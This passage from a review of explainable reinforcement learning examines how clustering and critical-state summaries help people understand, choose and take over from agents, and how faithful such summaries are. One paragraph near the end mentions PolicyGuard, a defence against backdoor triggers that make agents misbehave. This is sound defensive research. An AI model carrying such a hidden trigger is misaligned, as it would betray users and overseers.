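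*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives each cluster in a CAPS graph two extra numbers, the reward the agent can expect from there and the risk that it will break a safety rule. It also marks whether each action serves the task or safety. In a user study, people understood the agent about equally well with the extended graph and with plain CAPS, and better with either than with explanations of single decisions. The extra numbers don't seem to have improved understanding, but Shefin and colleagues argue that they help developers find and repair weaknesses.

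A cluster's risk is again an average over its states. If one state in twenty has a risk of 0.9 and the others 0.01, the cluster has a risk of about 0.05 and looks fairly safe. To find weaknesses, Shefin and colleagues look for individual states in which the policy takes an action whose risk exceeds a threshold.

### Clusters defined by where the agent goes next

CAPS groups states partly by the action the agent takes. The method in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* does not use the action. It groups states by how likely the policy is to lead from one to another, and measures how close two states are by the most likely path between them. For example, a two-step path with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72, so it is likelier than a direct move with a probability of 0.5. States joined by likely paths form a cluster, which the researchers call a meta-state. The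 method also gives a bonus for adding a state to a cluster if many of the paths out of that cluster pass through that state.

The method then picks *strategic states* from each cluster to serve as the agent's intermediate goals. A good strategic state lies on many paths out of the cluster but isn't close to those already chosen. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it adds the state that most improves the total at each step and never changes earlier choices.

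Suppose 40 paths out of a room pass through its main door, 38 through the square next to that door, and 25 through a second door on the far side. The algorithm picks the main door first. It then subtracts a penalty from each remaining state's count, for example 20 times the likelihood of the path from that state to the main door. If this likelihood is 0.9 for the neighbouring square and 0.1 for the second door, they score 38 − 18 = 20 and 25 − 2 = 23, so the algorithm picks the second door next. Greedy selection suits this problem because each additional state contributes less as the set grows. In the experiments, the researchers stopped adding states once another would have raised the total by less than 10 per cent.

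They illustrate the method on a grid of four rooms with the goal in the top right corner. The four clusters match the four rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states are the doors. In two of the rooms, the top strategic state is the door that leads directly into the goal room. Grouping the states by action instead puts all the squares where the agent moves up in one cluster, those where it moves left in another, and so on. These clusters are scattered across the rooms and hard to describe, but unlike the room clusters, they show the agent's move in every square.

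The method found the rooms using only the transitions between squares, without the floor plan, which is impressive. But the researchers chose the number of clusters to suit human understanding, and three or five clusters could not have matched the rooms as neatly. Larger games have too many states to process at once, so the researchers included only states within six or eight moves of the current one. The clusters then describe the agent's immediate plans, not its whole policy.

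In a user study with 32 analysed responses, people had to tell whether a Pac-Man agent had learned to eat food or to hunt the ghost. They did better with strategic states than with a display based on VIPER, the method that imitates a network with a decision tree (p = 0.01). They answered "unclear" less than 5 per cent of the time with strategic states and more than 25 per cent with VIPER. However, the strategic states appeared as ordinary game boards, while the VIPER display consisted of rules and maps of possible positions. Some of the difference may be because the boards were easier to look at.

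### Clusters built in during training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a network groups states by meaning even when they look different. They used CoinRun, Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper, four games from Procgen, a collection in which the software generates a new layout for every level. In Ninja, for example, the agent jumps from ledge to ledge and scores by touching a mushroom at the far right.

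They added a module to the agent's network and trained the two together with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, rather than analysing a finished agent. The module has two parts.

The first is a small network that turns the list of numbers for a state into a point on a flat map. It learns to preserve the similarities between states, which it calculates from the distance d between them:

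(1 + d²/20)^(−10.5)

Two states at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.60, and two at a distance of 3 have one of 0.02. Each similarity is divided by the total for all pairs, and the network is trained to make the results on the map match those for the original lists. t-SNE works similarly, but it has to arrange the points afresh for every set of states, whereas the trained module always sends a given state to the same place.

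The second part, a vector quantiser, keeps eight reference points on the map and gives each state the number of the nearest one. During training, the reference points move towards the states around them. The policy then takes the state's number, k, as an extra input, so it becomes π(a|s, k) instead of π(a|s).

The module has less weight while the agent plays badly, because the agent's states don't yet form clear groups. The weight is the average score over the last 100 episodes divided by 80 per cent of the highest possible score, capped at 1. An agent that averages 4 points out of a possible 10 would have a weight of 0.5.

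Zhang and colleagues describe the eight clusters in Ninja as follows:

| Cluster | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Walks along the first platform and makes a high jump to a higher ledge |
| 1 | Makes small jumps in the middle of the level |
| 2 | Walks from the left edge to where cluster 0 begins, or, if there is no higher ledge, crosses the first platform and prepares to jump to the next ledge |
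| 3 | Walks along a ledge and prepares to jump to a higher one |
| 4 | Makes a high jump and loses sight of the ledge below |
| 5 | Walks along a ledge and prepares to jump to one at the same height or lower |
| 6 | Makes a high jump with the ledge below still in sight |
| 7 | Moves to the right edge and touches the mushroom |

Most people would probably call clusters 4 and 6 the same skill. Cluster 2 can be interpreted in two ways. In FruitBot, where the agent steers through gaps in walls, many clusters represent situations rather than skills, such as being on the left while the wall is still some distance away.

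The agent also switches clusters often. In Ninja, it did so on 26.8 per cent of steps, barely less than the 27.1 per cent for an untrained network. In FruitBot, training reduced the rate much more, from 28.3 to 10.8 per cent.

As evidence that the clusters don't depend on appearance, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the pixels of the states in a cluster differed from the cluster's average image. In Ninja this difference averaged 87.6 with an untrained network and 141.5 with a trained one, and the other two games they measured showed smaller increases. This suggests that the trained network's clusters depend on more than pixel similarity. But a random grouping would also put very different images together, so the measurement doesn't show that the states in a cluster share a meaning.

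That depends on what people see in them. Zhang and colleagues cut recordings into clips, sorted the clips by cluster and hired 15 people to watch them. Each person evaluated two of three games, so every game had ten evaluators. They rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these average results:

| Statement | Jumper | FruitBot | Ninja |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clips in each cluster consistently show the same skill | 4.24 | 4.10 | 4.30 |
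| The clips match the description given | 4.36 | 4.16 | 4.20 |
| The skills help in understanding the game and the AI's decisions | 4.50 | 4.10 | 4.20 |

All nine averages are 4.10 or higher, but the evaluation includes no control grouping to compare them with, such as random clusters, clusters from an untrained network, or the right clusters with the wrong descriptions. The evaluators also received ready-made descriptions, and agreeing that a clip shows a high jump is much easier than coming up with that description unprompted. A simple control would be to cut each Ninja level into eight equal strips from left to right and describe what the agent does in each. Several of the real clusters correspond to the start, middle or end of a level, so the strips might score well too.

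A t-SNE map of an ordinary PPO agent showed no clear clusters. They appeared in agents trained with the module, which by Zhang and colleagues' account packs the states of a cluster more closely together, even in the network's original features. The module therefore helps to create the structure it reveals, so the results also don't establish their conclusion that networks group states by meaning on their own. The module did not noticeably affect scores, but two agents with the same score can still play differently, so the clusters describe the agent trained with the module and not one trained without it.

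Zhang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand, using eight because most clusters then had a single meaning. They warn that the clusters become chaotic when a policy is far from optimal, which seriously limits their use for finding out what is wrong with a bad agent.

### The wall and the mushroom

In cluster 7 of Ninja, the agent moves to the right edge and touches the mushroom. Zhang and colleagues found two consecutive states in which the agent passed from cluster 5 to cluster 7, and the wall at the right-hand end of the level triggered the change. This is surprising because the mushroom gives the reward, so one would expect the agent to start this behaviour when the mushroom comes into view.

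In another episode the wall was visible but the mushroom wasn't. Even so, the agent was in cluster 7, where it stayed while moving back and forth on a ledge for a long time.

The clusters revealed this by marking when the behaviour changed. A few clips of successful endings would not have revealed it, because the wall and the mushroom are normally close together. The evidence is limited to a few examples, however, and the researchers did not test the effect of editing the wall or the mushroom out of the picture.

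They did try this in Jumper, where the agent looks for carrots in a cave using a radar that shows their direction and distance. They removed the carrot from one picture in the cluster for touching a carrot below the agent, and the state stayed in that cluster. This test is more direct, but it used only one picture and checked which cluster the state belonged to, not what the agent did next. Relying on the radar is also a good strategy as long as the radar works. Zhang and colleagues worry about cases where sensors fail, such as a car that accelerates because its sensors show an empty road while its passengers can see people crossing.

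### Clusters of steps in language-model agents

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) cluster the steps that language-model agents take in up to 50 attempts at the same task. Each step is an action and the response to it. They use a separate text encoder to convert both into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Their clustering method, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of at least five steps and determines the number of clusters itself. Steps that fit no cluster go into an extra group for outliers.

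An attempt becomes a sequence of cluster numbers, such as 3, 3, 7, 1. Gill and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 33 attempts per task to predict from these sequences whether the remaining attempts would succeed. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. They tested three language models on three sets of tasks, leaving out tasks at which a model always succeeded or always failed.

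A classifier given only how often an attempt visited each cluster predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.92 on customer service tasks, 0.86 to 0.91 on function calling and 0.69 to 0.79 on medical diagnosis. Adding the order of the clusters improved the result by more than 0.01 in only one of the nine combinations of model and task set, and made it worse in several. A classifier that used the average of all the steps, without clusters, did better in five of the nine. The clusters therefore preserve a good deal of information about the outcome, but they are useful for giving people something to inspect rather than for improving predictions.

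Gill and colleagues draw such a picture for one retail task, showing 100 attempts moving through the clusters over their first 30 steps, coloured by how often attempts in each cluster succeed. The points where successful and failed attempts diverge are candidates for critical states. But a cluster that mostly precedes failure may not contain a bad decision, since it might consist of error messages caused by a mistake several steps earlier. Testing whether the choice made there matters would require stopping the conversation at that point and trying several responses, as Chen and colleagues did.

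Gill and colleagues form these unnamed clusters separately for each task, so cluster 3 in one task is unrelated to cluster 3 in another. The clusters also reflect similarity according to the text encoder, which may differ from similarity according to the agent's own model. Zhang and colleagues' clusters, by contrast, come from inside the agent, but producing them required changing it.

### What a name on a cluster warrants

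A good name for a cluster summarises what a viewer saw the agent do in its clips. The name also gives some reason to expect the same behaviour in new states that fall into the cluster, but this still has to be checked on recordings that were not used to choose the name.

The word "skill" also suggests that the agent has a separate ability it can switch on and off. Clustering can't show this, because k-means divides any collection of states into as many clusters as requested, even if the behaviour changes smoothly from one state to the next. Zhang and colleagues' design makes this testable because the policy takes the cluster number as an input. If the number were changed from 5 to 3 with the same picture, an agent with separate skills should prepare for a higher ledge instead of a lower one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the numbers might be useful for choosing between larger units of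 behaviour, but they report no such test.

People may also infer from a cluster's name that the agent responds to the thing named. "Touches the mushroom" and "goes to the right-hand wall" fit nearly all the recordings of cluster 7 equally well, and a person naming the cluster will probably choose the mushroom because touching it is the goal of the game. The two names lead to different expectations only when the wall appears without the mushroom. In the episode where this happened, the agent stayed by the wall, whereas someone relying on "touches the mushroom" would have expected it to look for the mushroom elsewhere.

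## What people learn from watching critical states

A viewer who expects the Ninja agent to look for the mushroom has drawn a false conclusion from genuine clips. Only experiments with people can show how often viewers make such mistakes and what they get right. The experiments on summaries measure four outcomes: whether people can pick the better of two agents, predict an agent's actions or tell when to take over from it, and name its goal, and whether they feel informed.

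Success on one of these outcomes doesn't guarantee success on another. A passenger could correctly prefer one car to another without knowing where either is likely to fail, or feel well prepared for the journey after learning nothing useful. Researchers also use "appropriate trust" for more than one of these outcomes, so two papers that report an improvement in it may have measured different things.

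### Picking the better agent

Amir and Amir's first experiment, in which selected clips did far better than the opening stretches of play, also included clips drawn at random from all of an agent's games. Random clips are a more demanding comparison than the opening because they come from every stage of play. They are more likely to show common situations than rare ones, so they give viewers a fair sample of what the agent usually does. All 40 participants judged every pair of agents with all three kinds of summary. The videos hid the score, so participants had to judge the agents by their play.

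The odds of picking the better agent were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001, but its test statistic (χ² = 6.93) gives about 0.008. Either value is significant. The difference was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, those trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. Amir and Amir suggest that the weakest and strongest agents differ so much that even random clips show it, while the two weaker agents are hard to tell apart with any summary.

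In a second experiment, 48 people compared agents by watching clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (the variant that favours variety) and at random. This time HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips on all three pairs of agents. For someone who would be right half the time with the worse summary, the last column of the table gives the success rate with the better one.

| Comparison | Experiment | Odds ratio | Instead of 50 per cent |
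|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against opening clips | 1 | 12.09 | 92 per cent |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 1 | 2.38 | 70 per cent |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2 | 3.06 | 75 per cent |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 2 | 5.15 | 84 per cent |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 2 | 4.2 | 81 per cent |

Most of the large advantage in the top row comes from how misleading the opening clips were. The two rows below it give a closer estimate of the effect of choosing important moments instead of ordinary ones.

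The figure of 4.2 may be somewhat too high, because people did worse with plain HIGHLIGHTS on the two weakest agents than they had in the first experiment. The difference between the two algorithms on this pair remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the HIGHLIGHTS answers from both experiments. The algorithms did not differ significantly on the other two pairs.

Participants' comments suggest how variety helped with the hardest pair. Many mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent, or one in which the slightly better agent ate ghosts. The capture correctly indicated which agent was weaker, but the better agent presumably gets caught sometimes too. If only the better agent's summary had shown a capture, the same reasoning would have led people to the wrong answer.

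These Ms. Pac-Man agents calculated their action values from seven hand-designed features. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether the result also holds for deep neural networks that learn from screen pixels. They trained three agents with different rewards. One received the game's ordinary rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

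Huber and colleagues divided 133 people into four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and two saw random clips, with five clips for each agent. One group of each kind also saw saliency maps that highlighted what influenced each decision. Because a single random summary might be unusually good or bad, the researchers made ten random summaries and assigned them to participants at random. Among people who saw no saliency maps, those with the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at picking the agent with the higher score.

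Important moments have therefore worked better than random ones for two kinds of agent, although both played versions of the same game. Participants in both studies had to choose one agent from each pair. Huber and colleagues call this a measure of appropriate trust, but it only tests whether people know which agent is better. Participants could not answer that neither agent was good enough, a judgement that a buyer comparing two unsafe cars would need to make.

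### Deciding when to take over

Someone supervising an agent has to judge it in particular situations as well as overall. Huang and colleagues ran two experiments on this. One examined how people react to different faults in a set of critical states, and the other compared critical states with other ways of getting to know a policy.

The experiment on faults used the game Pong and had 72 participants, about 12 for each of six versions. Huang and colleagues put the sets of critical states together by hand, rather than taking them from trained agents, so that each set had at most one fault.

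| What participants saw | What it suggested about the policy |
|---|---|
| Correct actions in the critical states | It can return difficult balls |
| The same, with one kind of critical state missing | It probably misses balls that need a quick move upwards |
| An extra state where nothing urgent was happening (two versions, one milder) | It treats a harmless moment as urgent |
| A wrong action in a critical state | It misses that kind of ball |
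| No states, only the statement that the policy wins 95 per cent of the time | It is good overall |

Participants then said whether they would take control in each of six positions. Before seeing anything about the policy, they had agreed that only two of the six were critical.

People who saw the wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and were more convinced that it needed their help than people who saw only correct actions (p < 0.0001 for all three). They also took control significantly more often in one position that was only mildly critical, and somewhat more often in one of the two critical positions (p = 0.05).

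Leaving out a critical state or adding an unnecessary one did not significantly change any of the three ratings. People who saw either fault tended to take over slightly more often in the critical positions, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.11). With about a dozen people per version, a modest effect could have gone undetected. Huang and colleagues also suggest that people assume a policy that can return one difficult ball can return another, because Pong is so simple.

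A wrong action is also easier for a viewer to notice than a missing state. The action appears on the screen, where anyone who knows the game can see that it is wrong. To notice a missing state, a viewer has to think of every situation the summary should include, compare that list with what it shows, and then recognise the missing situation when it comes up in play. The second passenger does all of this in the example of the imaginary car whose summary leaves out pedestrians away from crossings. The people in the Pong experiment mostly didn't, even though the game has very few kinds of situation to remember.

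Seeing the policy act correctly did not fully reassure people either. Almost half of those who had watched it do the right thing in a critical state still said they would take control in a similar one. They were only answering a question, though, so being cautious had no downside for them.

For the other experiment, Huang and colleagues trained two policies in their motorway simulator. The better one trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 steps on average. The worse one trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed once every 640 steps, only about 9 per cent more often, but it failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty people saw both policies. A third saw ten critical states for each policy, a third watched each policy drive for one minute, and a third saw what each policy did in randomly chosen states.

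Everyone then looked at nine traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control in each. People who had seen critical states were more likely to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference between the policies. The crash rates alone would have given people little reason to treat the two cars differently, so this result supports showing people critical states.

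The result less clearly shows that people knew *when* to take over. The worse policy failed in at least two of the seven critical situations, but the reported test combines people's answers for all seven. The same result could come from viewers who recognised the dangerous situations, as appropriate trust requires, or from viewers who had only become slightly more wary of the worse car in every situation.

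People who saw critical states were also less inclined to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues interpret this as greater trust combined with a better sense of which policy deserves it. Fewer interventions may well be an improvement with the better policy, but with the worse one it depends on which interventions people gave up. If they stopped interfering where the car was fine, they learned something useful, but if they also became less ready to take over in the two situations where it fails, the summary made them less safe.

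People's stated trust gives weaker support. The group that saw critical states rated the better policy higher on every question about trust, but the difference was not significant. They did agree significantly more with the better policy's choice of critical states (p = 0.01). At least two of the worse policy's chosen states were plainly not critical, and the others tended to show simpler traffic. Unnecessary critical states had hardly affected people's judgement in Pong. They may have been easier to notice here because everyone could compare two policies, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the simpler traffic.

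Menkes and colleagues' motorway study tested people on particular scenes, but its summaries were designed to make the car predictable rather than to show critical states. Experiments in which people predict an agent's next action have also used other kinds of summaries. In Huber and colleagues' 2021 review, all the listed studies that combined strategy summaries with action prediction used summaries designed for reconstructing the policy. The evidence on critical states concerns choosing agents and taking control, so it doesn't show whether people who have seen an agent's critical states can predict what it will do next.

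### Naming the agent's goal

A person who knows an agent's goal can predict much of its behaviour without seeing it. Huber and colleagues therefore asked participants to watch a summary of each Pac-Man agent, describe its strategy in their own words and select up to three objects, such as power pills or ghosts, that mattered most to it. Two researchers had decided in advance how many points each answer was worth. Participants who selected more than three objects received no points.

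People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips scored significantly higher on the objects than people who saw random clips, with or without saliency maps. This is probably because of how the algorithm selects states. If an agent is rewarded only for power pills, its action values differ most where it could gain or lose a pill, so its summary will tend to show pills. A random clip might just show the same agent crossing an empty part of the maze, which any of the three agents might do.

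The saliency maps used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's value for the chosen action and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, then among the neurons that fed those, and so on back to the pixels. At every layer the shares add up to the original value. Suppose the network values moving left at 12, and two neurons contribute 9 and 3. The first neuron passes 7 of its 9 to pixels that show a ghost and 2 to pixels that show a power pill. The second passes all 3 to the pill. The ghost then has a relevance of 7 and the pill 5, so the map would highlight the ghost a little more brightly.

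The saliency maps made no significant difference to people's scores. There was a trend for written descriptions to be best when people saw both HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and the maps, because the maps helped some of them notice that the agent paid attention to Pac-Man's own position. Most participants didn't mention using the maps. One wondered whether an AI should look around the whole board or concentrate on a small area. The question is fair, because the viewer has to guess how the influences on one decision fit into a plan that may take hundreds of steps.

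In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition*, Septon and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with a more direct source of information about goals. Reward decomposition splits the agent's reward into components and trains a separate set of action values for each component c. The agent chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose a car on a motorway can earn rewards for changing lanes, for speeding up and for being in the right-hand lane, and its values in some state are as follows:

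| Action | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-hand lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the left lane | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Accelerate | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The car moves left because that action has a value of 9, against 8 for the alternative. A bar chart of the top row shows that most of the 9 comes from the reward for changing lanes. A video of the same moment would show the manoeuvre but not the reason for it, and a viewer might equally think the car was overtaking a slow lorry.

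Septon and colleagues tested four kinds of summary on 127 people with motorway agents and on 159 people with Pac-Man agents. Each summary showed states chosen at random or by HIGHLIGHTS, as either short videos or still pictures with bar charts. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one mattered more to the agent, or that the agent was indifferent between them.

Bar charts led to significantly more correct answers in both settings, Pac-Man and the motorway. HIGHLIGHTS videos did better than random videos for Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not for the motorway. When people had bar charts, it made no significant difference overall whether the states were chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random.

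Septon and colleagues found some signs that combining HIGHLIGHTS with bar charts helped when an agent's preferences were nearly equal. One motorway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one Pac-Man agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than normal pills. The table shows how often people judged these two agents correctly.

| Agent | Random videos | HIGHLIGHTS videos | Random states with charts | HIGHLIGHTS states with charts |
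|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast motorway driver | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pac-Man ghost hunter | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

The confidence intervals for neighbouring figures overlap a good deal. Each question also had three possible answers, so guessing at random would be right a third of the time, and no group did better than that on the ghost hunter. Most people who saw random videos must have believed something definite and wrong about that agent.

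Septon and colleagues used different versions of HIGHLIGHTS in the two settings, which may explain why the motorway result seems to count against it. For Pac-Man, they measured importance as the difference between the best and second-best action values and included the rule that promotes variety. For the motorway, they used the difference between the best and worst values. The worst action in traffic is often one that causes a crash, so this formula may have selected near-collisions, where a driver that prefers speed and one that prefers the right-hand lane would both avoid the other car. Septon and colleagues suggest instead that the simulator allows too few kinds of behaviour for the choice of states to matter much, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

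The bar charts' good results also warrant caution. The researchers could not infer the Pac-Man agents' real preferences from the rewards, because a maze contains so many normal pills that together they can matter more than the valuable ghosts. They instead determined the correct answers by observing the agents' actions and action values over several games. The bar charts displayed the same kind of action values, so people who saw them had some of the information used to determine the answers. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. The results do show that people can read such charts, which was not obvious after the disappointing results with saliency maps.

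### Feeling informed

People choosing a summary, or a company deciding whether to provide one, will probably judge it by whether it seems helpful. In several of these experiments, participants also rated how helpful the summaries seemed, and their answers often had little to do with how much they had learned.

Amir and Amir's participants tended to find HIGHLIGHTS clips more helpful than random or opening clips, but the preference was significant only for the strongest agent. This may be because that agent could lure ghosts and then eat them, while the weakest had few abilities for any summary to show. It is harder to explain why people in the second experiment were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, although they chose correctly much more often. When they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, they were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with plain HIGHLIGHTS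 (an odds ratio of 2.82), but their choices were not significantly better.

Amir and Amir offer a plausible explanation. A short summary doesn't show what it leaves out, so people may think they have seen enough.

Septon and colleagues found the same gap with their bar charts, which made people more accurate than the videos did but not more confident or satisfied. Solomon and colleagues' study of policy updates also found differences in accuracy without matching differences in satisfaction. In all these cases, people with better information apparently didn't notice that it was better.

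People can also strongly prefer an explanation that doesn't measurably improve their judgement. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with summaries written by a language model. Their software produces the text as follows:

1. It records 50 episodes and describes every observation and action in words, such as "the agent is facing a locked door" and "move forward".
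2. It gives these descriptions, along with the rewards and an account of the task, to the language model and asks for a concise summary of the policy. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.
3. It generates several summaries this way, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the lists.
4. It ranks the summaries by their distance from the average and keeps the one in the middle. A summary very close to the average tends to be too general, and one far away may dwell on details.

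In the experiment, three agents had to find a key and unlock a door on a small grid. The first had a wide view and unlocked the door in 93 per cent of its attempts. The second could see only a 3 × 3 area and succeeded in 77 per cent. The third moved at random and never succeeded. Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed answers from 192 of them. Each person watched an agent for two minutes and then rated a written summary and a video summary of it on eight qualities, such as clarity and completeness.

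Participants rated the text higher on all eight qualities, and 75.5 per cent preferred it for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But they had just watched the agent for two minutes, so they were judging how well each summary described something they had already seen. Their preference may not apply to people who need a summary because they have no time to watch the agent.

In another task, participants saw either the written or the video summary of an agent and had to pick that agent out from three short videos, repeating this for each of the three agents. They did better than guessing with both kinds of summary. Admoni and colleagues state that participants performed "equally well or better" with the text, but none of the three comparisons showed a significant difference. An earlier version of the paper, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), gives odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76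 and 1.39, which fall on both sides of 1 and so show no consistent advantage for either format. The study could have missed a modest difference in either direction, so it does not prove that the two formats are equally good.

The text did make people significantly more confident about one agent, the one with the narrow view (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate. Participants' comments suggest why. Several said the text explained the agent's reasons, while the video left them to interpret what they saw. One believed the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall.

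The language model inferred any reasons it gave from descriptions of what the agent saw and did. It had no access to the agent's code or neural network. "Turns right at walls" is a reasonable summary of many recorded turns, but a patient viewer could have drawn the same kind of conclusion from the video. Readers seem to have taken someone else's written summary as a fact about how the agent works, whereas people who watch clips at least know that the interpretation is their own.

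The most detailed evidence on confidence comes from Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of these agents' decisions and had to identify the goal each time. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

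- a video from the agent's training that begins in a situation similar to the current one
- a description and a chart of the rewards that the agent expects over the next 40 steps
- a sentence stating the agent's next action
- a saliency map for the next action

None of the four was a summary of critical states, so the results don't show how well one would have done. The training video comes closest because it shows a stretch of behaviour, but the software selects it for its similarity to the current situation, whether or not anything important is happening.

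Random guessing would give the right goal 25 per cent of the time. In the table, confident answers are those marked "confident" or "very confident". The last column gives people's average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well they understood the agent's goal from the explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
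| Training video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38 per cent of these were correct. When they were neutral or unconfident, they were right 31 per cent of the time, so confidence was a very weak guide to accuracy. It was most useful with the training video, where accuracy mostly rose with confidence. It was misleading with the sentence about the next action, where people were right in only 21 per cent of the 48 answers they marked "very confident".

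The ratings of understanding are misleading in the same way. People felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the training video, although the sentence barely helped them. "The agent will move left" is easy to understand, but an agent might move left for any of the four goals. People rated the chart of expected rewards lowest, so a developer relying on these ratings would have dropped it first, even though it improved accuracy more than the sentence or the saliency map did.

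However, the chart's advantage came mainly from one goal. Only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative expected rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs, and they did so about half the time. For the other three goals, they were close to chance. Even the training video worked much better for some goals than for others. People recognised the agent that went for energy pills and ghosts in 69 per cent of cases, but when the goal was to eat dots, they chose "energy pills and ghosts" slightly more often than the right answer. An agent clearing a maze of dots will also come across energy pills, and a short clip may not show which of the two is its goal.

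Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, that there were only four questions per explanation, and that the agents sometimes played badly, which could make their goals hard to recognise. Better instructions or more skilled agents might have raised the scores. But confused participants would ideally have reported low confidence, and most didn't.

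This matters most for an agent with an unexpected goal. Towers and colleagues included the agent that tries to lose lives because someone looking for faults has to recognise irrational behaviour as well as sensible play. People who saw its saliency maps most often chose the answer that it was trying to eat dots (37 of 100 cases).

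## Whether a summary is faithful to the policy

Someone who mistakes an agent that is trying to lose for one that is eating dots may have watched carelessly, or may have seen an explanation that fits both. Even a careful viewer can learn about a policy from a summary only if the summary is faithful to it. Researchers use this word for at least three properties:

- *Genuine clips*: the agent really did what the clips show.
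- *True inferences*: the agent behaves elsewhere as the clips suggest.
- *Decisive states*: the agent's choices in the states labelled critical really affect the outcome.

Clips cut from unedited recordings are always genuine, but they can lack both of the other properties. Suppose a car moved into the left lane of an empty motorway only once, early in training, when it still steered badly, and crashed. It now estimates the value of that move at −100 and of staying in the right lane at 10, although the true value of both is 10. The difference of 110 puts the empty road at the top of the importance ranking, so the summary consists of five genuine clips of the car keeping to the right. A viewer will probably conclude that the car never uses the left lane, but it overtakes there whenever it meets a slow lorry. The states are not decisive either, because forcing the car to change lanes on the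 empty road would not reduce its return.

Decisive states can also mislead viewers. If five clips show a car braking for pedestrians in daylight, its choice matters greatly in each, but a viewer may wrongly expect it to brake at night as well. Lage and colleagues' reconstruction accuracy measures how often simulated observers make such inferences correctly. Testing whether states are decisive requires an experiment on the agent.

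### Replacing the agent's actions

The experiment, usually called a fidelity test, works as follows:

1. Record an episode and rank its steps by importance.
2. Start the episode again and repeat the agent's actions up to the selected steps.
3. Replace the agent's actions in those steps with random ones.
4. Let the agent finish the episode, and compare the return with the original.
5. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen steps.

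The comparison with randomly chosen steps is necessary because random actions do some harm at almost any step. Suppose a Pong agent wins 90 of 100 rallies. If it acts randomly in the 20 steps ranked most important in each rally, it wins 25. If it acts randomly in 20 randomly chosen steps, it wins 80. The agent loses 65 more rallies than normal in the first case and only 10 more in the second, so the ranking has identified steps that matter.

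Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, proposed a test of this kind and a new way of ranking steps. They train a model called a Gaussian process to predict an episode's final reward from a record of its steps. The model bases each prediction on the outcomes of similar episodes, and a formula called a kernel defines the similarity. If a new episode closely resembles several wins and only slightly resembles a loss, the model predicts something close to a win. The model also includes a predictor designed to show people how strongly each step influenced the prediction, and this influence serves as the step's importance.

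*PolicyGuard* (2026), a defence against backdoors (hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave), uses a similar model. Its kernel adds a similarity between steps, kₜ, to a similarity between whole episodes, kₑ:

k = α₁²kₜ + α₂²kₑ

If α₁ and α₂ are both 0.5, two episodes with a step similarity of 0.9 and an episode similarity of 0.3 have a combined similarity of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.3.

Ranking steps by how well they predict the return can mislead, because a step can predict the return without affecting it. Once the ball has passed the paddle in Pong, the picture on the screen predicts the loss of the point perfectly, but nothing the agent does can prevent it. The same objection applies to a method for video described by Saulières, in which one network predicts the return from some of the frames and another learns to hide the frames that the prediction doesn't need. The remaining frames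 are enough to predict the result, but the agent's choices in them may not have produced it. The replay test can expose this mistake because it changes what the agent does.

### Where the agent can afford to act at random

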